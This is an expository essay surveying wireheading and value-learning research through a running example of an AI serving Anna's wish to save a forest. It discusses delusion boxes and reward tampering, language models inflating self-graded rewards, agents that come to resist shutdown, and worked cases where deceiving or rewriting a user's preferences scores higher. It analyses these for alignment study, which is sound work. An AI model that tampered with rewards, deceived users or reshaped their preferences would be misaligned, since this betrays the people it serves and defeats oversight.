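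One critic objected that what a desire is about depends on the surroundings as well as the brain. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and works a switch. Nobody can tell from the thermostat alone whether its "goal" is to warm or cool the room, because that depends on whether the switch is connected to a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, a superintelligence that first came across a wireheaded human might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first came across humans living as their distant ancestors did, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies, even though the brains would be basically the same.

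Ku replied that meaning involves more than the thing referred to. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning. Philosophers express this with an intension, a rule that gives what a thought would refer to for each way the world might be. Anna's brain can contain such a rule even though the forest is miles away. Under that rule, her thought of the forest refers to trees if trees caused her experiences, and to a film set if a film set did.

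The critic also asked for whom the explanation is supposed to be better. A being that could track every particle in Anna's head could predict her every word without mentioning forests or wishes, so attributing thoughts to her would not improve its predictions. The critic would therefore want to instruct such a being to model people by people's own standards of what counts as having a thought about something. Ku answers that a physical state that plays the right role is a belief or a desire, whether or not anyone needs the concept to make predictions.

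Ku's ranking gives the powerful predictor a standard to follow, since it favours short, charitable interpretations whoever the interpreter is. But somebody chose that standard, and under a different one Anna's thoughts could be about different objects. The critic therefore seems partly right, because Anna's brain determines what she is thinking about only in combination with a rule for interpreting brains, and that rule is another normative assumption.

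Having the AI rely on the brain's reactions only in ordinary surroundings, where they still track what they normally track, would not exclude the reaction to heroin, which people take in ordinary surroundings. Someone would also have to decide which surroundings count as normal, and that seems hard to do without already knowing a good deal about what people value.

### When Anna's concepts don't match the physics

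Both proposals assume that the AI's description of the world contains the things people care about. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku takes the ontology of the world (the list of the kinds of things it contains) as given, perhaps by an oracle or by a model the AI has already inferred. Oesterheld works with cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. He says someone would have to translate his formulas into the real laws of physics, and that using them would require information about every particle.

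The laws of physics describe particles and fields but don't define forests. A forest is presumably some arrangement of particles, but Anna has never had to decide exactly which arrangements count. Loggers might take a tenth of the trees, or clear them all and plant a spruce plantation on the same ground. The function *u*₁ has to return a number for each case, and Anna's brain may not yet contain an answer.

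A false belief inside the concept causes a worse problem. Suppose Anna wants to preserve the untouched forest, but villagers planted it two hundred years ago. No possible future contains what she wants to preserve, so her utility function gives 0 to every history the AI could bring about. Protect, Deceive and Stimulate all score 0, and the AI has no reason to prefer one to another.

A friend would guess that Anna still cares about the old trees. The AI needs a rule for finding the nearest match when a concept doesn't refer to anything. The nearest match could be the planted forest, a truly untouched forest in another country, or the picture of an untouched forest in Anna's mind, which certainly exists. An AI that chose the picture would again be serving her experience. Ku's theory may be especially vulnerable to this problem, because sense data refer to their own occurrence and so always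 have something to refer to, while the constructions built on them can fail to refer.

The choice of ontology can affect how an AI balances one person's preferences against another's. A commenter on Ku's summary observed that if everyone agrees two outcomes are the same and the program merges them, the distances between people's rankings change, which changes the compromise the program reaches.

### The delusion box

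Suppose the AI does end up with a definition of *u*₁ that concerns the trees. It still has no direct access to the true history, only cameras and satellite pictures. If its designers score it by what those show, it can fake its own evidence as easily as it could have faked Anna's.

In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device they call a delusion box. The device can be anything that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends, and the agent observes only the result.

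A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation, so it can program the box to make the reward always 1. At first it may not be sure that such a box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to this, and *r̄* the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *p* · *r̄* + (1 − *p*), because the best the agent can hope for in a world without the box is 1. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

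*p* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

If honest work on the forest earns 0.6 on average, the agent will switch by the time it is about 71% sure. Doing well at honest work only delays the switch. An agent that expected to earn 0.95 from honest work would need to be a little over 95% sure, but it can become that sure by exploring, because the box is really there.

Two other kinds of agent also use the box. One recognises from its observations that it has reached its goal, and the value of reaching it halves with each step of delay. If protecting the forest takes ten steps and producing the matching observations takes seven, a one-in-eight chance that the box exists is enough for the agent to pursue the box instead. The other is rewarded for predicting its next observation, so it uses the box to give itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because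 it learns nothing about the world from inputs it wrote itself. It would still be poorly suited to protecting a forest, since it values finding things out regardless of what it finds. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove most of them.

They also consider an agent whose code is part of the world, where other things can change it. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box gets full reward for as long as its code stays intact. Under fairly natural conditions, it does best by behaving like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Anna and her forest would no longer matter to such an AI's reward, but it would have a strong reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

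In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested a very simple delusion box on real systems. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, an external score of the answer determined the reward. In a second condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In a third, the model's own grade was the reward.

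When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, grade inflation peaked at about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and was about 0.55 otherwise.

Control over the reward explains the difference of 0.37. The other 0.55 looks like overconfidence, but some of it may come from the external score, which compares a summary's wording with a reference and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do its task.

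These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and to tamper they only had to write a higher number. The result is still relevant to brain-based schemes because the inflation was worst where quality was hardest to define, and judging whether an AI has done what Anna wants is surely more like judging a summary than checking arithmetic.

### Giving the AI a goal about its model of the world

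In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) looks for a remedy in how people avoid deluding themselves. He can't see or hear his dogs, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. That judgement depends on his mental model of the dogs and not on anything he is observing. When he watches a film, his observations are false, but he knows the film is make-believe and doesn't update his model of the real world.

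He proposes to build an AI's goal in two steps. The AI first infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed. It then calculates utility from the states of that model:

utility = Σ P(*z* | actions and observations) · *u*(*z*)

where *z* is a possible hidden state of the world, such as the forest standing or the forest gone. (Hibbard's full formula also lets utility depend on the actions and observations themselves.) Because the AI's own actions are part of the evidence, faking a camera picture achieves nothing. The model takes into account that the AI faked the picture, so the probability that the forest is standing doesn't go up.

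In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent directly observes a variable that is either true or false and may change at random every fourth step. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. If it keeps watching, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses a delusion box, it can no longer see the variable and has to guess every time, so its average falls to 0.5. The agent therefore chooses not to use the box.

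He acknowledges that he has given two examples and not a general proof. Both examples also favor his conclusion, because the agent's whole task is to know something, so blinding itself directly lowers its score. An AI that protects a forest needs sight only to find the loggers. It gains nothing by faking its evidence, but it would also lose nothing by doing so if it could do nothing more for the forest.

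The approach depends on the AI having a good model. Hibbard later wrote that someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the utility function must depend on the AI's entire history, because the model does. New evidence can therefore change the value of something that happened long ago, which seems right. If the AI discovers today that last year's satellite pictures were wrong, it should revise its view of how well it did last year.

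The designers must also write the goal before the AI has learned its model. They can only write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and hope it matches something the AI later learns. If it matches nothing, the AI fails or keeps searching, as it would with Anna's untouched forest. If it matches the wrong thing, a model-based utility function gives no protection, because it only prevents the AI from deceiving itself, and the AI may still have every reason to deceive Anna. If the specification matched her pleasure, for example, the AI would track her pleasure accurately and stimulate her to increase it.

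### Learning the goal from a signal the AI could fake

In Hibbard's approach, designers have to specify the goal by hand, which brain-based schemes are meant to avoid. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) let the AI learn the goal from a reward signal. The AI treats each reward as evidence about a person's unknown utility function and tries to maximize that function.

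Making preferences refer to the world doesn't by itself remove the temptation to wirehead. Suppose a chess-playing AI assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that its judge dislikes seeing it lose, so that a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that the judge likes it, so that a loss is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both hypotheses. The AI can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to always read +1. Only the second hypothesis predicts a reward of +1 after a loss, so the AI will conclude that the judge wanted it to lose, and it therefore values this plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, their agent is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent.

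Their constraint compares the reward the AI expects to observe, allowing for anything it has done to its sensors, with the reward it would expect from its beliefs about the person's utility function alone. Without tampering, the two should agree. The AI may take an action only if they agree in every state the action might lead to. Losing with a sensor fixed at +1 fails this test, because the AI is certain to observe +1, while its beliefs about the judge give +1 a probability of only 1/3. The AI then evaluates the permitted actions using its present beliefs. Losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the AI prefers the neutral position.

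In the paper, the judge always sees the true state, and tampering happens between the judge and the AI. But one can treat everything between the forest and Anna's verdict, including her eyes and her beliefs, as part of the sensor. Suppose the AI gives a weight of 0.8 to *u*₁ and 0.2 to *u*₂, and reads a verdict of 0 or 1 from her brain. If it deceives her and the forest is lost, it will certainly read a 1, but its beliefs about her goals imply only a 0.2 probability of a 1. If it stimulates her brain to give a 1 and the forest is lost, neither goal is fulfilled, so its beliefs about her goals imply a probability of 0. The constraint forbids both actions because the two predictions differ. Under Protect, they agree whether or not the forest survives, because Anna knows the truth.

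Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could work properly, reverse every reward, always show −3 or always show +3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at +3. The constrained agent formed its beliefs about ten possible utility functions from two states that the designers knew were free of tampering. Under most settings, the constraint allowed it to choose only states with a working sensor.

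The proof covers an AI that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to later work. They also leave open what to do when a person's concepts don't match the AI's, a problem known as ontology identification. Some tampering also passes the test. In the chess example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes it, although the AI has no incentive to cause that.

A more serious difficulty is that some utility functions assign high utility to the tampered reading itself. Everitt and Hutter describe one that is at its maximum whenever the sensor shows the maximum. It fits every reward the AI could observe, so no evidence counts against it, and only a low prior can keep the AI from believing it. *u*₂ is such a function if the AI's sensor is Anna's feeling that the forest is safe. An AI certain of *u*₂ would predict a 1 after Deceive in both ways, so the constraint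 would not prevent it from deceiving her.

One tentative proposal is to limit the AI to utility functions that add up contributions from every part of the world in the same way. A sensor is a tiny part of the world, so its reading could hardly affect the total. This assumes that the person cares about all parts of the world about equally, but Anna cares about one forest.

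## Whether the excluded pleasure could be real welfare

A scheme that makes Anna's preferences refer to the forest treats Deceive and Stimulate as failures. But Anna would enjoy both, and some philosophers hold that the enjoyment would make her life better whatever happened to the trees. If they are right, an AI that refuses the electrode on her behalf denies her a benefit.

### Three theories of welfare

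Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. *Hedonism* (2015), a handbook chapter, defines hedonism as the view that all and only positive experiences are good for you, and all and only negative ones are bad for you. Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill defended versions of this view. A hedonist would judge the forest case by the pleasure measure, P, and choose Stimulate.

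The main rival is the desire theory. In its simplest version, getting what we want is good for us in itself, and wanting something that doesn't come about is bad for us (Heathwood 2014, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). Most desire theorists add that stronger desires count for more. On this theory, Anna benefits from getting what she wants even if she feels nothing and never finds out what happened. This is close to the satisfaction measure, U, and it favours Protect.

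On a mixed view, a person benefits from a desire only if it is fulfilled and she believes that it is. Suppose the AI could run an open campaign with a 0.6 chance of saving the forest, or a secret one, which Anna would never hear about, with a 0.9 chance. A simple desire theorist would choose the secret campaign for her sake, but on the mixed view only the open one can benefit her.

If bad news works the same way, so that losing the forest harms Anna only when she knows about it, an AI that follows the mixed view would try to save the forest and lie about its failures. An outcome scores 1 if the forest survives and she knows it, −1 if it is lost and she knows it, and 0 otherwise. Protect then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the AI works just as hard to save the forest but hides the loss whenever it fails, it scores 0.6.

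### Nozick's experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. In his 1989 version, you enter for life and forget having entered. Everyone can have a machine, so you needn't stay out to look after other people. Nozick expected most of us to refuse. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* lists his reasons: we want to do things, to be a certain kind of person (he called someone floating in the tank "an indeterminate blob"), and to be in contact with reality.

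Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. If only experiences made a life go well, entering the machine would be best for us.
2. Nearly all reasonable people, thinking only of their own good, would refuse to enter.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
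5. So experiences are not all that makes a life go well.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains why the argument needs to appeal to best explanations. Most people value wealth, but that doesn't show that someone indifferent to it is mistaken. The article also reports Silverstein's hedonist reply that pleasure shapes all our desires, including our attachment to reality. Even if he is right, what causes a desire can differ from what the desire is for. Happy summers among the trees may have made Anna want to save the forest, but she doesn't want it saved in order to have more happy summers.

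Many philosophers treated the argument as decisive. Dan Weijers, who has run several experiments on it, listed 28 scholars who had written that it refutes hedonism or similar theories. Since about 2010, experimenters have been testing whether people really refuse, and why.

### What people choose

Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that one should also ask people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, put this question to undergraduates. The students imagined a visitor telling them that, because of a mistake, their whole lives so far had been a computer program, and offering to unplug them. Some were told nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

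In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to keep familiarity from favoring either reality or the machine. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in each and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, and participants say which would be best for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, again asked people about themselves, and in one version added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

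| Experiment | People | Choice | Share favouring the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, first study | 79 | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Stay in, knowing nothing about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Stay in, or be an artist in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Stay in, or be in prison | 87% |
| Weijers, first study | 82 | Boris, happier in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland | 81 | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
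| Weijers, 2018 | 140 | Enter a much more enjoyable machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 68% |

(The percentages for de Brigard follow The Chronicle of Higher Education, which reported how many students chose to leave.)

De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. On this account, people refuse Nozick's machine because they are used to reality, and stay in it if they think they have always lived there. He concluded that refusing is not evidence that people value contact with reality. He restated this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), adding that some people may simply be avoiding a risk.

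His own results don't quite support such a strong conclusion. In the reversed case, status quo bias should keep people in the machine, yet 13 of the 24 students who were told nothing about their real lives chose to leave it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the version of this experiment in which real life meant prison. Three students (13%) chose reality in that version, but most people who value reality would still not go to prison for it.

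Weijers's first study gives a rough idea of how much status quo bias matters. The share of participants favouring the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the Boris story than in Nozick's scenario. Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant details from the scenario, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Only the last change targeted status quo bias alone, though deciding for a stranger may also reduce it.

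Some of the remaining difference comes from people who don't accept the terms of the story. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine worried about something he had ruled out, such as a malfunction. Professional philosophers also misread or resisted the scenario in some way, including one who answered that his girlfriend would be sad. Löhr found this in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39% of other people.

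That answer breaks the rules, but it also suggests a motive that status quo bias doesn't cover. A person who leaves a machine they have lived in all their life loses everyone they have ever known, and wanting to keep those people isn't obviously irrational. Weijers's 2018 surveys support this explanation. The share favouring the machine rose from 42% to 68% when family and friends were out of reach either way, although the machine could offer only convincing copies of them. When people say they value reality, much of what they value may be particular other people.

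Rowland's result is harder for a hedonist to explain. Boris has no status quo to return to and gains no pleasure by choosing reality, yet 73 of 81 people chose it for him. The survey had no option for "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious flaw. But Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. Indifferent people should also have divided about equally between the two options.

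A different objection seems stronger. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality for Boris, because he loses nothing by it and there is a 1% chance that it does him good. The experiment therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. When pleasure and reality conflict, as in Weijers's version, people disagree about which to choose. Rowland's explanation is that many people value both, but value pleasure more. This would also explain why de Brigard's students were much more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

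Weijers and Nicholls (2018) reject both the claim that nearly everyone would refuse Nozick's experience machine and the claim that valuing reality best explains the refusals. The surveys seem to justify their view that Nozick's argument isn't conclusive. But the surveys don't show that hedonism is true, since we would expect a minority, or even a narrow majority, to choose the machine if people cared about several things.

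None of these machines is quite like Stimulate, which gives Anna pleasure without giving her false beliefs. A closer match is the pill in *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), which improves how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. In that study, 53% chose the pill, compared with 29% for the machine. But when Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university in 2021 whether it would be good for every sentient being to be connected to a machine giving constant, heroin-like pleasure, only 5.3% said yes. The questions differ in several ways, including who is affected, so the gap has no single explanation. Still, it suggests that people who would accept a drug for themselves may reject constant pleasure for everyone.

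### Desires that never touch a person's life

Desire theorists also have a problem, because people want things far outside their lives. In an example from Derek Parfit, you meet a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and years later he is cured without your knowing. On the simple desire theory, his cure makes your life go better. In Shelly Kagan's example, someone hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime, and the theory implies that he is better off if it is.

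Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, though he admitted it may be unclear which desires this excludes. It might well exclude Anna's desire about the forest. If so, an AI that maximised her welfare by this definition would have no reason to protect the trees except for their effect on her, and it could produce that effect by deceiving her.

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, thinks this restriction is a mistake because many desires that aren't about our own lives are important. He would instead count a fulfilled desire only if the person is aware that it is fulfilled. On his view, your wish for the stranger's recovery benefits you only if you hear that he has recovered. A case from James Griffin counts against this view. If someone cheats you out of an inheritance you never expected, you seem to be worse off even if you never find out.

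The problem of remote desires may matter less for an AI that serves Anna than for a theory of welfare. Anna can want the forest to survive for its own sake, and ask for help, without claiming that its survival benefits her. If the AI's job is to do what she wants, it can protect the forest without settling whether this makes her life better. The problem still matters if the designers justify the AI by the good it does her, or if they want it to weigh her wish against somebody else's pain.

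### Heathwood's argument that the theories coincide

After requiring awareness, Heathwood drops the requirement that the desire be fulfilled. On the resulting theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person believes she is getting what she wants, and badly to the extent that she believes she isn't, with stronger desires counting for more. This is close to the belief measure, H, except that H uses what Anna's brain state indicates about the world rather than what she believes.

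Heathwood then improves hedonism by treating pleasure as an attitude, that of being pleased that something is so. If pleasure were a particular sensation, a hedonist would have to say that someone who wanted peace and quiet, and got it, was not doing very well. On Heathwood's account, that person can take pleasure in the quiet, and a massage is pleasant if the person getting it is pleased to be feeling it.

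The last step is to define pleasure in terms of desire and belief. A person is pleased that something is so if and only if she wants it for its own sake and, at the same time, believes it is so. If this is right, "her life contains pleasure" and "she believes she is getting what she wants" describe the same fact, and the best form of hedonism is the best form of desire theory.

Heathwood tests the definition on some apparent counterexamples. He once wanted a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, got it, and hated it. He replies that he stopped wanting it at the first mouthful, so the desire and the belief never overlapped. His wife surprised him with a shoulder massage, which he enjoyed. He hadn't wanted it beforehand, but he did as soon as it began. He wants to floss and knows that he is flossing, but he doesn't enjoy it at all, because he wants it only as a means to healthy teeth.

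A smoker who craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them is a harder case, because she wants the one in her hand and knows that she is smoking it. In *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only genuine attraction counts towards welfare. This could answer the smoker case by excluding her craving, but it may also make welfare depend on pleasure again, if the only way to tell genuine attraction from a mere disposition is to ask whether she likes the thing.

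If the two theories do coincide, the combined theory favours wireheading Anna. Under Deceive, she wants the forest to survive and believes it has, so she has all the welfare the forest could give her. Under Stimulate, she may come to want the sensation while she is having it. She knows she is having it, so she believes this desire is fulfilled, and it may outweigh her worry about the trees.

Heathwood allows for readers who dislike this. They can add a requirement of truth, so that being pleased about something real is worth more than being pleased about an illusion. Both hedonists and desire theorists can add it, and he concedes that the real division may be over whether to do so. In the forest case, the decision depends on how much a false belief is worth. Let a true belief that the forest has survived be worth 1, a false one *k*, and knowledge that it is lost −1. Then:

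Protect: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

Deceive: 0.1 + 0.9*k*

Deceive wins if *k* is greater than about 0.11. Someone who values a true belief eight times as much as a false one would still have to recommend lying to Anna, because the lie also spares her the bad news.

Heathwood doesn't think truth affects welfare. In his view, a deceived life can be high in welfare but low in dignity, virtue or achievement, and we confuse these scales when we call it a bad life. An AI designer could agree with him and still forbid deception because people want more than welfare from an AI.

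Some philosophers think that certain things, such as knowledge and mutual love, are good for people whatever their attitude to them. Parfit suggested another way to combine the theories, in which what is good for someone is both to be engaged in such things and to want to be. A life of electrical pleasure would then contain little of value even if the person wanted nothing else. To use this in an AI, however, somebody would have to write the list of good things, which brain-based schemes are partly meant to avoid.

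### People who would choose the pleasure

Between 16% and 68% of the people in Weijers's surveys favoured the machine. Some had probably misunderstood the question, but others may have thought it over and decided they cared most about how their lives feel. A rule against every outcome that maximises pleasure would override the preference of this second group.

Excluding the pleasure would be particularly hard on people who are suffering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone with chronic pain or depression could reasonably want to enter the machine. In the first of his 2018 surveys, Weijers found that people who had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to favour entering. He hadn't yet corrected for the large number of traits he tested, so this may be a coincidence. The finding could be evidence that depression distorts judgement, or that depressed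 people know better than others what the pleasure would be worth.

A desire theorist can reply that the theory includes no such rule. If a man wants pleasant experience for its own sake, then giving it to him fulfils his desire, and U goes up. Stimulating Anna is a problem because she wants something else. This reply seems right, but many people judge that a life in the machine is a poor one even for someone who chose it, and a desire theorist has to disagree with them. So Nozick's example, usually used against hedonism, also gives some reason to doubt desire theories.

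### Whether preference is the right starting point

All of this assumes that Anna has a preference between pleasure and the forest before an AI looks for one. Yet the share of people favouring the experience machine varies with details of the question that should hardly matter. Perhaps many people have no settled preference about such machines and form one when asked.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. A single utility function also hides the possibility that some values have no common scale. Anna might care about the forest and about her brother's job at the sawmill without having a rate at which she would trade one for the other. A utility function must contain such a rate, so an AI that fits one to her brain will assign her a rate even if she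 has none. The paper suggests that a model could instead leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

They also point out that the theory of maximising expected utility does not specify which preferences are acceptable, so it does not distinguish Anna's wish to save a forest from a wish to destroy one. They would align each AI with standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

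This would deal with the forest case fairly directly. A good assistant doesn't drug its client or give her forged reports, and we can say so without deciding whether pleasure is welfare. But people would have to agree on the standards, and the surveys suggest they would disagree about exactly these cases. An assistant also has to know what its client wants, so the role reduces the need for preferences but doesn't remove it. And because the standards come from negotiation, a model of Anna's brain could help an AI follow them but couldn't supply them.

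Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked at how alignment researchers use the word "values". They started from four influential papers, collected 576 that cite them, and kept 94 that treat value alignment as a central subject. They read each one and recorded, among other things, whether it defines value, treats value as one thing or several, and assumes that value can be measured. Most of the papers never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

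The choice of starting papers probably made this result more likely. Three of the four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so work that cites them will tend to use the same methods. The criticism still applies to a large and influential body of research. Smart and colleagues also seem to go too far in associating utility theory with the belief in a single value, such as pleasure. A utility function can include love, knowledge and a forest if the person is willing to trade them off against each other, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that willingness.

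### Letting each person decide

A designer who can't settle these disputes can still adopt some rules that risk little. When two plans would give Anna the same pleasure, the AI can choose the one that leaves her in touch with reality. She loses nothing by this if hedonism is true, and gains if it is false. The same reasoning weakened Rowland's experiment, but it works well for an AI that is unsure what is good for people.

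It doesn't help when pleasure and reality conflict. For those cases the designer could let each person's own preferences determine how much experience counts. Give the forest's survival a weight of *w* in Anna's preferences and her pleasure the remaining 1 − *w*. With the invented pleasure scores of 0.5 for Protect and 1.0 for Stimulate:

Protect: 0.6*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 0.1*w*

Stimulate: 0.1*w* + 1.0(1 − *w*) = 1 − 0.9*w*

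The AI protects the forest if *w* is above 0.5, meaning that Anna cares more about the forest than about feeling good. If *w* is below 0.5, the AI stimulates her with the electrode.

This policy is reasonable, and probably the best of those considered here, but it isn't neutral. A committed hedonist will say that people who give *w* a high value are mistaken about their own good, and that the AI harms them by going along with it. The designer can answer that people are entitled to make this choice even when it makes them worse off, much as a doctor respects a patient's refusal of treatment. Many hedonists could accept that answer, but it is a moral position about how to treat people, which brain scans can't establish.

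The policy also needs a value for *w*, and the value the AI measures may depend on how it asks. Status quo bias will raise *w* if Anna imagines giving up her present life for an electrode, and lower it if she imagines giving up an electrode she has always had. An AI that measured 0.6 one way and 0.4 the other would have to choose between opposite actions, and nothing in Anna's preferences would determine which question was fair.

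Even a perfectly measured *w* describes Anna only as she is now. If the AI is allowed to act on whatever weight it finds in her brain, it could first lower her weight on the forest and then give her the electrode she has come to want.

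## Stopping the system from changing what people want

An AI whose goal concerns the forest itself, rather than Anna's feelings about it, can still let loggers cut the forest down. This can happen if the AI's score depends on what Anna will want later as well as what she wants now, because changing her preferences may be easier than satisfying them.

### Adding up a life

The satisfaction measure, U, scores the history of the world by the preferences of one brain at one moment. Oesterheld wanted a measure of how well things go for everybody, so he adds up U over every moment and, at each moment, over every physical structure that exists then:

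total = Σ U(*a*, *i*), over all moments *i* and all structures *a* present at *i*

A scheme that serves only Anna would keep just the terms for her brain. Divide the rest of her life into 100 moments, so that there are 100 Annas to satisfy. Each of them judges the entire history, including what happens before and after her own moment. If the AI protects the forest, each Anna gives an average score of 0.6. If it rewrites her preferences after moment 10, the first ten Annas still want the forest to survive and give 0.1 each. The other 90 want whatever is already so and give 1 each:

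Protect: 100 × 0.6 = 60

Rewrite: 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 1 = 91

Rewrite scores higher than Protect if the AI does it at any time up to moment 44, and highest if the AI does it at once. Safeguards against false evidence don't help, because the later Annas know exactly what happened to the forest and are getting what they want.

An AI could raise the full sum even more easily by building new agents that want something simple, because the sum covers every agent that ever comes into existence. A thousand machines that each want a certain stone to stay where it is could add 90,000 points over the same 90 moments. A machine designed to guard a stone has a goal, unlike the "meaningless" structures that Oesterheld expects to have only constant utility functions, which assign every history the same value. Counting only Anna solves this problem, unless a copy of Anna also counts as Anna.

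### A craving and an endless supply

In 1984 Derek Parfit described a case that raises the same difficulty for theories of welfare. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant in itself, but it would become very painful if you didn't satisfy it within an hour. You always can, because the person will also give you a lifetime's supply of the drug. If your life goes better whenever a strong desire is fulfilled, this offer would benefit you greatly. Parfit thought most of us would rather not be addicted.

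His remedy was to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, or about a large part of it. You may want the injection each morning, but you would prefer a life without the addiction. This handles the addict's case, but an AI that can rewrite preferences could also rewrite your preference about your life as a whole.

Stimulate works on Anna much as the drug works on the addict, except that it also gives her pleasure. Once it has made her crave the current, continuing it satisfies a preference she really has. In the earlier example, the weight she gives to feeling wonderful rose from 0.2 to 2, while the forest kept a weight of 1. To keep the craving from deciding the result merely because it is strong, we can rescale each set of weights to add up to 1. If stimulation starts after moment 10, the first ten Annas give Stimulate 0.25 each and the other 90 give it 0.7 each, for a total of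 65.5, while Protect gets only 50.

Forbidding an AI to create cravings would prevent this, but the designers would still need a rule for cravings that already exist. For example, if somebody else had implanted the electrode and Anna begged for it to stay on, the AI would have to decide whether to turn it off.

### A model of preferences that an AI can influence

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change as well. Their "dynamic reward" version has five parts:

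- *S*, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- *A*, the AI's possible actions
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* leads to world *s*′ and cognitive state θ′
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step

The same step can get a high score from one θ and a low score from another. If no plan is best under every cognitive state the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. The designers must then choose a further rule for which states' scores count.

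In one example, an AI can show a man conspiracy theories. He would score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up the scores he gives at the time, influencing him is worthwhile by the third exposure, when the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems built to maximise clicks over time implicitly use this rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

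They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions, no chance events and no way to reverse the change. If the AI can get a higher average score per step from the changed person than it could ever get from the unchanged one, and it plans far enough ahead, then every optimal plan changes the person. Any score the AI loses by making the change doesn't matter in the long run, because it loses it only once. The forest case involves chance, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the same reasoning applies, since the rewritten Anna gives 1 at every moment and the original gives 0.6.

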